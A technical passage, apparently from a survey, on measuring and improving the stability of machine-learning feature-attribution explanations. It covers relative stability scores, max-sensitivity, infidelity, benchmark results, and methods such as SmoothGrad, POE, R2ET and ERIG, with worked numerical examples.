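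$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x) - z(x')\|, \varepsilon\right)} .$$

The three measures are called relative input, representation and output stability, although a high value means an unstable explanation. The division inside the norms is done feature by feature, so a score that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 contributes 0.2. The maximum is taken over neighbours with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

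For the cubic, RIS is 2.1 for the gradient and 3.31 for Integrated Gradients, whether the input is in metres or centimetres. ROS, however, depends on the scale of the model's logits, because its denominator is an absolute change. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the proportional change in a gradient explanation the same but reduces ROS to a tenth.

A model with two features shows how much the scores can differ. Its hidden layer computes $h = (x_1, x_2 - 1)$ and its output is $z = h_1^2 + h_2^2$, so its gradient is $(2x_1, 2(x_2 - 1))$. The table ignores $\varepsilon$ and any change in the predicted class.

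| Input | Gradient | Local Lipschitz score | RIS | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1.1) | (2, 0.2) | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| (1, 1.001) | (2, 0.002) | 2 | 1001 | 1 |

RIS is very large in the last row because the second attribution score is nearly zero. Moving $x_2$ from 1.001 to 1.002 doubles that score from 0.002 to 0.004, so a 0.1% change in the input produces a 100% change in the score. A reader would call $(2, 0.002)$ and $(2, 0.004)$ the same explanation. RRS stays at 1 because the gradient is exactly twice the representation, so the two always change in the same proportion.

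RIS also depends on where each feature's zero is. If the model received $x_2 - 1$ as its input, as it would after standardisation with a mean of 1, RIS would be 1 everywhere. Standardisation also puts average feature values close to zero, where a tiny movement counts as a very large proportional change in the input. This increases the denominator of RIS and can hide a large change in the explanation. For a binary feature with value 0, the proportional change is undefined.

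ROS has a different weakness, because the explanation can change while the output stays the same. In this example, all inputs on a circle around $(0, 1)$ have the same output, but the gradient points in a different direction at each of them. For neighbours on that circle, the denominator is $\varepsilon$, so the score depends on the researcher's choice of $\varepsilon$. Models with more features than outputs generally have such neighbours. A random sample will rarely contain a neighbour with exactly the same output, but the sampled neighbour whose output changes least can still determine the maximum.

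Dividing by the length of the whole attribution, and by the length of the whole input, avoids most of the very large values. At $(1, 1.001)$ this version of RIS is about 1.4. It becomes very large only where all attribution scores are close to zero.

One could also divide a method's max-sensitivity by the average difference between its explanations of two random inputs. If the cubic's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, two random gradients differ by 4 on average and two Integrated Gradients scores by 2.4. Dividing by these numbers gives 0.16 for the gradient and 0.14 for Integrated Gradients. This measure also has no units, but it ranks the two methods in the opposite order from RIS, so removing the units doesn't settle which method is steadier.

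### The bounds between the relative scores

Agarwal and colleagues link the three scores through the model's own Lipschitz constants. If $L_1$ is the constant of the map from the input to the representation and $L_2$ that of the map from the representation to the output, they state that

$$\mathrm{RIS} \le \lambda_1 L_1\, \mathrm{RRS}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS} \le \lambda_2 L_2\, \mathrm{ROS},$$

with $\lambda_1 = \|h(x)\|/\|x\|$ and $\lambda_2 = \|h(x)\|$. The idea is that the representation can't change much when the input changes little. An explanation that is steady relative to the representation should then also be steady relative to the input.

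The first factor should be its reciprocal, since the preceding line of the proof gives $\|x\|/\|h(x)\|$. Even the reciprocal is valid only if one divides by the lengths of whole vectors. The definitions divide feature by feature, so $\lambda_1$ has to be the largest $|x_i|$ divided by the smallest $|h_i|$. In the two-feature model at $(1, 1.001)$, where $L_1$ and RRS are both 1, the printed bound limits RIS to 0.71 and the reciprocal limits it to 1.41. The feature-by-feature bound is 1001, which is the true value of RIS. The second inequality holds for both kinds of division.

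In the paper's own test on the Adult income data, RIS stayed below the computed bound for all seven explanation methods, and the bounds were on average 233% higher than the measured values. The two-feature example shows why this result can't be relied on for other models.

### The relative scores in the experiments of 2022

Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each of the German credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets. They explained 100 test points and 50 perturbed copies of each point with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP. They also generated random attributions as a control. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output scores, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average.

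They compared medians and plotted logarithms, which is sensible because the ratios can become very large. Median RIS was lower than median RRS and ROS for every method. We can learn little about the explanations from this gap, because the three denominators measure different things.

The choice of representation also weakens the contrast between the scores. RRS was introduced for cases where a model activates different neurons for two similar inputs. But for the network, it was computed from the hidden values before the ReLU step, which change at a constant rate even where a neuron switches on. For the logistic regression, it was computed from the logits, so RRS and ROS tracked the same quantity.

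### Thirty-two tabular datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, returned to the older, absolute scores but tested them on far more data, using 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each dataset, then chose up to five test records per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three misclassified.

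The experiment compared three explanation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model to sampled feature subsets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the output. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 200 samples per explanation. Each record had 20 perturbations, with sizes between 0.01 and 0.05. The results fall into ten groups according to the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. The table gives the mean stability scores for correctly classified records in four of these groups.

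| F1 score (%) | Average sensitivity: LIME | Kernel SHAP | Ablation | Max-sensitivity: LIME | Kernel SHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.134 | 1.046 | 0.067 | 0.132 | 1.875 | 0.697 |
| 75–80 | 0.454 | 1.142 | 0.203 | 0.466 | 1.348 | 0.798 |
| 90–95 | 0.181 | 1.362 | 0.641 | 0.172 | 2.592 | 3.531 |
| 95–100 | 0.374 | 1.399 | 0.078 | 0.344 | 1.834 | 1.483 |

LIME has the lowest mean max-sensitivity in all ten groups, for both correctly and incorrectly classified records. Ablation has a lower average sensitivity than LIME in five of the ten groups of correctly classified records. Two of the three models consist of decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds. These jumps could explain why ablation does better on average sensitivity than on max-sensitivity.

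The numbers are hard to interpret because LIME's mean maximum is below its mean average in three of the four rows, which is impossible if both came from the same 20 perturbations. The two metrics must therefore have used separate draws or different settings, although Pereira and colleagues describe a single perturbation process.

The scale of the attributions is also unclear. The highest max-sensitivity for ablation is 72.6. If the explained output is a probability, each ablation score lies between −1 and 1, and two vectors of 150 such scores can be at most 24.5 apart. Only one dataset has more than 150 features. The value of 72.6 therefore suggests division by a small number or an output other than a probability. It also shows how much a single value can affect a group mean, since it helped raise the mean of its group to 12.8.

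LIME's lead may partly reflect its small coefficients, which change little in absolute terms. LIME fitted a ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, and used a narrow kernel that gives distant samples almost no weight. Sampling noise probably raised Kernel SHAP's sensitivity, which averages close to 1 or higher in nearly every group, because 200 samples are few for datasets with 93 features on average. Repeated runs on the same record would have shown how much of its score is noise.

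Pereira and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy does not determine the quality of its explanations. They find a weak to moderate positive correlation between average sensitivity and the number of features. Part of that correlation may also be due to scale, since Euclidean distance tends to grow with the number of entries in the vectors being compared.

### Ranking within each setting

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets. For each combination of dataset and model, they ranked the methods on each of 17 metrics, then averaged the ranks. They averaged ranks rather than raw scores because raw scores differ in scale between settings, so a few settings could dominate the average. With ranks, a single outlier like the 72.6 above could give ablation only one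 bad rank.

They also used a Friedman test to check whether all methods perform alike and, where it rejected this, pairwise Wilcoxon tests to find which methods differed. Many differences in rank were not statistically significant, so a gap between two average ranks is weak evidence until a test supports it.

For stability, they estimated max-sensitivity and average sensitivity from ten perturbations with a radius of 0.02. The two metrics ranked the methods similarly, with attention rollout first, followed by raw attention, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The two attention methods derive their attributions from the weights a transformer uses to combine its tokens (word pieces or image patches).

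Ranks remove differences in scale between settings but not between methods. If one method's attributions were always ten times as large as another's, the first method would tend to rank worse on stability in every setting. Attention weights are small positive numbers that add up to 1, so two sets of them can't be far apart. The formula for max-sensitivity in *DocXEval* compares unscaled attributions. Unless the code scales them, part of the attention methods' lead may come from the size of their numbers. Scaling the attributions before ranking the methods would test this.

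### New scores in 2025 and 2026

Three recent proposals change what a stability score compares. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that two inputs can look similar to a person but not to the model. In one of their examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a classifier mislabel about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it mislabel 85%. If the explanations of such copies change, the cause may be a fragile model rather than a fragile explanation method.

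The output similarity-based robustness (OSR) score counts a neighbour as similar only if it lies within a distance $\rho$ of $x$ and its logit for the class predicted at $x$ is within $\delta$ of the logit at $x$. OSR is the average Euclidean distance between the attribution at $x$ and those at similar neighbours. Because the output difference only determines which neighbours count, a neighbour with an unchanged output doesn't inflate OSR as it does ROS. The logit condition is also finer than a filter on the predicted class.

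To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate generative adversarial network for every image, in which one part generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The score therefore depends on which images the generator produces, as well as on $\delta$ and $\rho$. The training loss as printed penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than $\delta$, the opposite of what the definition requires, so the inequality is probably reversed. OSR compares unscaled attributions, so it still depends on their units.

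Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. If $\Delta(x)$ is the expected change in the attribution, then

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)} .$$

With Gaussian noise on the input, $\Delta$ is average sensitivity. Other versions measure how much the explanation changes after adding a redundant feature, between successive versions of the model, after a shift in the data, or from one time step to the next. These are useful for a forecasting system retrained every month, where input noise is only one reason explanations change.

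ERI scores from different methods aren't on a common scale, even though the formula puts them all between 0 and 1. An average change of 0.1 gives an ERI of 0.91, but multiplying the attributions by ten raises the change to 1 and lowers the ERI to 0.5. Averaging ERI over inputs can also rank methods differently from averaging the changes themselves. If a method's attributions change by 0 at one input and by 4 at another, its mean change is 2 and its mean ERI is 0.6. A second method whose attributions change by 1.5 at both inputs is more stable by mean change but less stable by mean ERI, which is 0.4. Sengupta and colleagues leave image data out of their main table because changes in attributions with so many dimensions aren't directly comparable with those for tabular data and time series.

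The values in that table should be treated with caution. It lists a change of −0.2885 for SHAP between model versions, but this change is an average distance, which can't be negative. For brain recordings, the random baseline changes by 7.07 under input noise but by only 0.0042 between time steps, although independent random attributions should differ about equally in both cases.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, leave the input alone. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, they measure the separation by

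$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)} ,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the separation is 0.55 if their means are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 if they are two apart. An explanation is $k$-stable if its top $k$ features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold.

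Multiplying all the attributions by 10 leaves $d$ unchanged, so this score does have a common scale. But it measures only the randomness of the explanation method. The plain gradient gives identical results in every run, so it would be perfectly separable however fast it changes between inputs. For random methods, $k$-stability shows how far down the list a change in order between two neighbouring inputs deserves attention. If only the top three features are separated, a swap between the fifth and sixth may be due to chance.

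### How far the rankings agree

LIME ranks above Kernel SHAP in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, but Conti and colleagues find SHAP more stable than LIME on all four of their datasets. For a random forest trained on the heart disease data, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% of inputs, and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for 36%. On two other datasets, SHAP was more stable for every input. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the rankings may reflect the number of samples as much as the methods. On those two datasets, SHAP had enough samples to return practically the same values in every run, whereas 200 samples for dozens of features leave plenty of noise.

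LIME's rank also changes between the two large benchmarks. In *DocXEval* it ranks behind occlusion, which works much like feature ablation, but on tabular data it has a lower max-sensitivity than ablation. In the 2018 experiments, LIME was less stable than gradient methods. Studies use different kernel widths, penalties and numbers of samples for LIME, so each result applies to a particular configuration rather than to the method in general.

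The choice of distance between attributions may matter less. When Sengupta and colleagues recomputed their scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances, the rankings of explanation methods had Spearman correlations of at least 0.92. With eight methods, a correlation that high still allows three pairs of adjacent methods to swap places, so the result supports broad statements about good and bad methods better than a claim that one method narrowly beats another. Saifullah and colleagues examined agreement between metrics more formally, but only for faithfulness and complexity. For stability, the evidence is that max-sensitivity and average sensitivity rank the methods in a similar order.

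### What to report with a score

A reader can compare two stability scores only if the reports state more than the name of the metric. Besides the neighbourhood and the number of neighbours, the following details can change the number or the ranking:

- the explained output (probability or logit, and for which class) and the units or scaling of the inputs;
- the formula for the difference between attributions, including any normalisation, the treatment of scores near zero and the use of signed or absolute values;
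- the explanation method's settings, and for a random method, the score from repeated runs on the same input;
- the way the scores were combined over inputs and datasets, with the spread as well as the mean or median;
- for ranks, the full list of competing methods and a test of the differences.

Publishing the median length of the attributions also helps. A max-sensitivity of 0.5 is a small change if the attributions typically have length 20, but a drastic one if they have length 0.4. Readers can then roughly convert an absolute score into a proportional one without rerunning the experiment.

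## Checking that a stable explanation is still faithful

A method that ignores the model and returns the same attribution for every input is perfectly stable. Its local Lipschitz score, max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and similarity-weighted loss are all 0, at any radius and with any kernel, and its astuteness is 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that this constant explanation may be nonsense even though it is optimal under every variant of sensitivity.

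A constant explanation is perfectly stable, but it is correct only for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. For any other model, making the gradient explanation more stable eventually makes it wrong, so a stability score should be reported with a measure of faithfulness.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Tadesse and colleagues mainly use gradient matching, the squared distance between the attribution and the model's gradient at the same input. Yeh and colleagues instead test how well the attribution predicts the effect of changing the input. They draw a random change $I$, subtract it from the input and compute the infidelity

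$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot E(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term, $I \cdot E(x)$, is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the second is the change that the model produces. Lower infidelity is better.

The choice of $I$ can change which explanation is more faithful. For the cubic $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is 12. If $I = 0.1$, the gradient predicts a change of 1.2 and the model's output changes by 1.141, so the infidelity is 0.0035. A constant explanation of 3 predicts a change of 0.3, and its infidelity is 0.71. But if $I = 2$, which moves the input to 0, the output changes by 8. The gradient predicts 24 and the constant predicts 6, so the constant is much more faithful.

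Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient minimises infidelity when $I$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time. When $I$ is the whole difference between the input and a baseline, infidelity is lowest for explanations whose scores, multiplied by $I$, satisfy completeness. Being faithful to the model's slope at a point is therefore different from being faithful to the effect of a large change, and explanations of the first kind are often much less stable.

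### Should an explanation be steadier than its model?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. If an image classifier relies on different background noise in each picture, a more stable explanation would hide this fault from an engineer who is looking for it.

Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data, such as a disease, may need an explanation that is more stable than the model. But such an explanation describes the model's behavior around an input and may be wrong about its behavior at the input itself, so users should know which of the two an explanation describes.

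Yeh and colleagues also give an argument against instability that applies to both purposes. They prove that an explanation that changes much faster than the function it explains must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If the predicted change differs a lot between two neighbouring inputs but the model's actual change hardly differs, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

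The ripple function $0.001\sin(1000x)$ is an extreme example. Its gradient ranges from −1 to 1, so for $I = 0.1$ the predicted change ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, but the output never changes by more than 0.002. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.0097 on the worst infidelity near $x = 0$, and the true value is about 0.01. An explanation of 0 everywhere would have an infidelity of at most 0.000004. For $I = 0.0001$, however, the gradient is almost exactly right. Part of the dispute is therefore about how large a change the user has in mind.

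*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of stability. It argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover causally faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour. This is a reason to distrust an explanation that changes erratically, but only a weak reason to trust a stable one, since an explanation that is the same for every input would also pass a stability test.

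Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already has robust explanations. They also prove that blurring a non-robust model by composing it with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, but they argue that this may make the explanations less faithful to the original model. For gradient explanations, "robust" has to refer to the model's gradient as well as its output, or the ripple function would count as robust.

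### Smoothing with a kernel

Yeh and colleagues show that blurring can also make an explanation more faithful. Their method works with any attribution method:

1. Choose a kernel $k(x, z)$ that gives each point $z$ around $x$ a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Compute the attribution at many points $z$ drawn according to those weights.
3. Average the attributions and return the result as the explanation for $x$.

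With gradients and a Gaussian kernel, this is SmoothGrad, whose Lipschitz constant has a known bound if the model's slope or output is bounded. The smoothed attribution is $E_k(x) = \int E(z)\,k(x, z)\,dz$, and Yeh and colleagues bound its infidelity by

$$\mathrm{INFD}(E_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(E, z)\,k(x, z)\,dz .$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are both measured relative to the mean squared error from using the attributions at the points $z$ to predict the model's response at $x$. $C_1$ measures how much the model's response varies between $x$ and those points. $C_2$ measures the squared error that remains after averaging the attributions, so it is small when errors in opposite directions cancel.

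Smoothing is guaranteed to bring the infidelity below the local average if $C_2 + 2\sqrt{C_1} \le 1$, which requires $C_1$ to be below 1/4. The theorem as printed allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt 2$, but the denominator of its bound is negative when $C_1$ exceeds 1/4. The guarantee therefore applies only when the attribution varies much more than the model's response does and the attribution's errors cancel.

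The ripple function meets this condition easily. With $I = 0.1$ and a uniform kernel that covers a whole number of ripples, both constants are below 0.0001. The gradients average to zero, and the infidelity falls from about 0.005 to less than 0.0000003. The cubic does not meet the condition when $I$ is very small. The gradient is then exactly right at every point, so all the error in the yardstick comes from the model's own variation and $C_1 = 1$.

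Smoothing also helps with their two-feature function, whose gradient switches between $a$ and $b$ from one diagonal strip to the next. At $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient makes $b$ look irrelevant, but raising $b$ by 4 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large area gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts this increase of 2 and is nearly the same everywhere. The averaged gradient would be wrong for an increase of 0.05 in $b$, which has no effect at that point.

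In the 2019 experiments, Yeh and colleagues smoothed three kinds of attribution on three image datasets. The table gives max-sensitivity and infidelity before and after smoothing for some of them.

| Data | Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients, not multiplied by the image | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
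| CIFAR-10 | Gradient times image | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet | Gradient times image | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Guided backpropagation times image | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both infidelity and sensitivity in every case. Of the 24 pairs of numbers they report, 22 improved and two were unchanged to two decimal places. The perturbations in these tests replaced large parts of the image, so the lower infidelity applies to large changes and doesn't establish that the smoothed attributions match the model's slope.

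Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful even as it becomes more stable. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. On ImageNet, the attribution they built to minimise infidelity was the most faithful in the comparison, with an infidelity of 0.04, but also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33.

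A small test with 16 people gives some idea of how much these gains matter to a reader. Each person saw explanations of two models, one relying on a picture and the other on its caption, and had to say which input each model relied on. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised participants' accuracy only from 47% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. With the minimal-infidelity explanation, accuracy was 88%. Each percentage is based on 32 answers, so the difference between 47% and 50% is a single answer.

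### Smoothing that gains no stability

For the cubic, more noise makes SmoothGrad's explanation less faithful without making it more stable. SmoothGrad adds $3\sigma^2$ to every gradient, so the differences between gradients at different inputs stay the same. The squared distance from the true gradient is $(3\sigma^2)^2 = 9\sigma^4$, which rises from 9 at $\sigma = 1$ to 144 at $\sigma = 2$.

On an exponential function, Tadesse and colleagues found, SmoothGrad could even become worse on both counts. The formulas for one feature show why.

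| Model | SmoothGrad attribution | Differences between inputs at $\sigma = 1$ | Squared gradient error at $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$ | unchanged | 9 |
| $e^x$ | $e^{\sigma^2/2}\,e^x$ | 1.65 times as large | $0.42\,e^{2x}$ |
| $\sin x$ | $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos x$ | 0.61 times as large | $0.15\cos^2 x$ |

The sine is the only example where smoothing makes the attribution more stable but less accurate. On the exponential, smoothing mixes in the much steeper gradients to the right of $x$, so the attributions of neighbouring inputs move further apart.

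SmoothGrad does better than the gradient on the cubic by the other measure of faithfulness, infidelity. At $x = 1$, the gradient is 3 and the SmoothGrad attribution is 6. If the change $I$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the gradient has an infidelity of 42 and SmoothGrad has an infidelity of 33, the lowest possible for changes of that size. So SmoothGrad can be defended here as a description of the model's response to larger changes, but not as a way to make the explanation more stable.

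### Optimising both properties directly

Changing the noise level of SmoothGrad is thus an unreliable way to trade faithfulness for stability. Tadesse and colleagues make the trade explicit with a method they call POE (Property Optimized Explanations). For a fixed list of inputs, let $G$ be the matrix of gradients, with one row per input, and $W$ the matrix of attributions to be found. With gradient matching and the similarity-weighted loss, POE minimises

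$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|w_n - g_n\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,n'} \|w_n - w_{n'}\|^2\, S_{nn'} ,$$

where $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ set the importance of faithfulness and stability. The second sum equals $2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top L W)$, where $L$ is the graph Laplacian. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives a system of linear equations:

$$(\lambda_F I + 2\lambda_R L)\,W = \lambda_F G .$$

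Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose two inputs have gradients 1 and 3, and the similarity weight and both trade-off weights are 1. The equations are then $3w_1 - 2w_2 = 1$ and $-2w_1 + 3w_2 = 3$, which give $w_1 = 1.8$ and $w_2 = 2.2$.

| Attributions | Gradient error | Stability loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (the gradients) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.8 and 2.2 (the solution) | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
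| 2 and 2 (constant) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

As $\lambda_R$ grows, both attributions approach 2, which gives the constant explanation. With other similarity weights, the solution shrinks sharp differences between similar inputs much more than gradual ones. If a pattern of scores is an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the solution multiplies it by $\lambda_F / (\lambda_F + 2\lambda_R\mu)$, and patterns that alternate between similar inputs have the largest eigenvalues.

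For the cubic at inputs 1, 1.1 and 2, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1 and both trade-off weights equal to 1, the attributions change from 3, 3.63 and 12 to 3.22, 3.41 and 12. The attributions for the two similar inputs move closer together, while the one for the distant input stays the same. Replacing the kernel with uniform weights would give 5.75, 5.84 and 7.04.

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE on polynomial, periodic and exponential functions. AGG searches for the best weighted average of existing explanations, and MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to find a collection of explanations with different trade-offs. For most functions, only POE covered the whole range of optimal trade-offs. Changing the settings of SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes made them worse on both properties.

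AGG was limited by the six explanations it combined, three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME. On the cubic, for example, any weighted average of SmoothGrad attributions is $3x^2$ plus a constant, so averaging them can't add stability. MOFAE missed large parts of the range, including the most stable explanations for the cubic and exponential functions, and gives users no control over which trade-offs it returns. Results were similar for ten images and a pretrained network, with the competing methods clustered in one corner of the range.

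POE has an advantage in this comparison because it minimises the two losses used to score the methods. The comparison shows that the other methods could do better on those losses, but not whether people would find the resulting explanations more useful or how POE would do on a different measure of faithfulness.

POE's main practical limit is scale. On small problems it took almost no time, compared with 0.39 seconds for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. It slows down when a property requires solving a quadratic program, and Tadesse and colleagues list scalability as a limitation. Even the linear system can get large. Their grid of a million inputs has $10^{12}$ pairs, and storing a weight for each would take about 8 terabytes. The uniform weights in their experiments avoid this because they give the solution a simple formula. A kernel with many zero weights would also help.

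A less obvious drawback of optimising for a fixed list is that each explanation depends on the other inputs in the list. If we add a third input with gradient 9 to the two-input example, the first input's attribution rises from 1.8 to 3.86, although neither that input nor the model has changed. A kernel that gives distant inputs little weight limits this effect. For inputs outside the list, Tadesse and colleagues use a Gaussian process, with weights from an inverse kernel.

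### Training the model for stable explanations

All these methods change the explanation but not the model. If we can retrain the model, we can look for a version whose faithful explanations are already stable.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a generalised form of their Lipschitz score to train self-explaining networks. Such a network has the form of a linear model, but a neural network computes its coefficients from the input. With one feature, the model is $f(x) = \theta(x)\,x$ and the coefficient $\theta(x)$ is the explanation. The slope of this model is $\theta(x) + x\,\theta'(x)$, so the coefficient differs from the slope by $x\,\theta'(x)$. The cubic $x^3$ can be written with $\theta(x) = x^2$, which gives a coefficient of 1 at $x = 1$, where the slope is 3. Training $\theta$ to change slowly makes the coefficients steadier and brings them closer to the true slope, but the model becomes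 less flexible as $\theta$ approaches a constant.

Smoother gradients have a similar effect in ordinary networks. Yeh and colleagues propose adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst small change to each training input. They show that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on the size of the gradient and the Hessian, and infer that adversarial training makes gradients smooth. The bound does not establish this, because it guarantees that small penalties lead to a small adversarial loss, but not that a small adversarial loss leads to small penalties.

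On MNIST, their adversarially trained network had better explanations by both measures. For the gradient times the image, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Max-sensitivity cannot exceed 2 when attributions are scaled to length 1, so the scaling must have differed for at least some of the numbers. Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so a network with a narrower range of outputs gets a lower infidelity even if its explanations are no better.

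Results on tabular data are less favourable. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues present R2ET, a training method that aims to keep the top $k$ features the same. An earlier paper on R2ET, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), reports the percentage of the top eight features that remain in the top eight after an attack on the explanation. The table shows three ways of training the model.

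| Data | Attribution | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gradient | 87.6 | 68.4 | 92.1 |
| Adult | Integrated Gradients | 71.8 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Bank | Gradient | 83.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | Gradient | 84.2 | 84.2 | 92.0 |
| COMPAS | Integrated Gradients | 94.7 | 82.4 | 100.0 |

Adversarial training did not beat ordinary training for any attribution method on these three datasets. R2ET usually helped, but on the Adult data it made gradient explanations more stable and Integrated Gradients less stable. After retraining a model, evaluators should therefore measure stability with the explanation method that people will use.

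*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) found empirically that making text classifiers more robust also made their explanations more faithful. It cautions that its faithfulness metrics may not be comprehensive and that the link has no theoretical explanation yet. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) stabilised the explanations without changing the model. Its procedure, MeTFA, slightly lowered the faithfulness of two image explanation methods on the standard metrics, but improved it on new metrics that also reward robustness. Because the new metrics combine both properties, they can't show how much of one was given up for the other.

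### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* proposes a method, ERIG, that controls the trade-off with one number, the temperature $\tau$. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the input. At each step it divides the change in the model's output among the features. Feature $i$ gets the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} ,$$

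where $g_i$ is the gradient for that feature. Adding up its shares of the output change over all steps gives its score.

The paper splits the change in an attribution between neighbouring inputs into two parts, one from the model's response and one from changes in the shares $w_i$. The bound on the second part is proportional to $1/\tau$, so a high temperature $\tau$ stabilises the shares, but it also makes them more equal. In the limit, every feature gets the same score, the total change in output divided by the number of features, so the explanation no longer distinguishes between features.

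The shares are always positive, which limits the method's faithfulness at any temperature, because a feature that lowers the output still gets a positive score. For the model $2x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the correct contributions, 2 and −1. ERIG gives 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 3$, and 0.51 and 0.49 at $\tau = 100$.

In tests on ImageNet with six networks, ERIG's max-sensitivity was 31 to 200 times lower than the next-best method's. Much of this lead may come from ERIG's smaller attributions. The lead was only 1.4 to 13 times on the paper's version of relative input stability, which divides by the length of the attribution.

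ERIG was about as faithful as the strongest competitors, with an average lead of 0.44%. The paper acknowledges that the three faithfulness metrics depend only on the ranking of pixels. They are therefore poorly suited to use alongside max-sensitivity, which depends on the size of the scores. If the squared gradients are much smaller than $\tau$, the shares are nearly equal but still in the right order, so an explanation that barely distinguishes between pixels can do well on both kinds of metric.

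According to the paper, stability and low noise alone do not guarantee faithfulness, and its tests support this. Faithfulness peaked at a temperature of about 3, but the noise metric kept improving as the temperature rose. By that metric, the best explanation would give every pixel the same score.

### Which tasks benefit from stable explanations

How much faithfulness to give up depends on what people do with the explanation. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) developed a way to study this with simulated users. They produce explanations optimised for a chosen property, train a simulated user to make decisions from inputs and explanations, and measure its performance on new inputs. They tested faithfulness, complexity and robustness (defined as the local Lipschitz score).

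According to Tadesse and colleagues' summary of the results, robust explanations were better than faithful ones for counterfactual reasoning, where users work out what the model would do if the input were different. For auditing whether a model complies with rules, faithfulness mattered more than low complexity. This fits the argument from use, because someone asking a "what if" question applies an explanation to a different input from the one it was made for, while an auditor wants to know what happened in this case.

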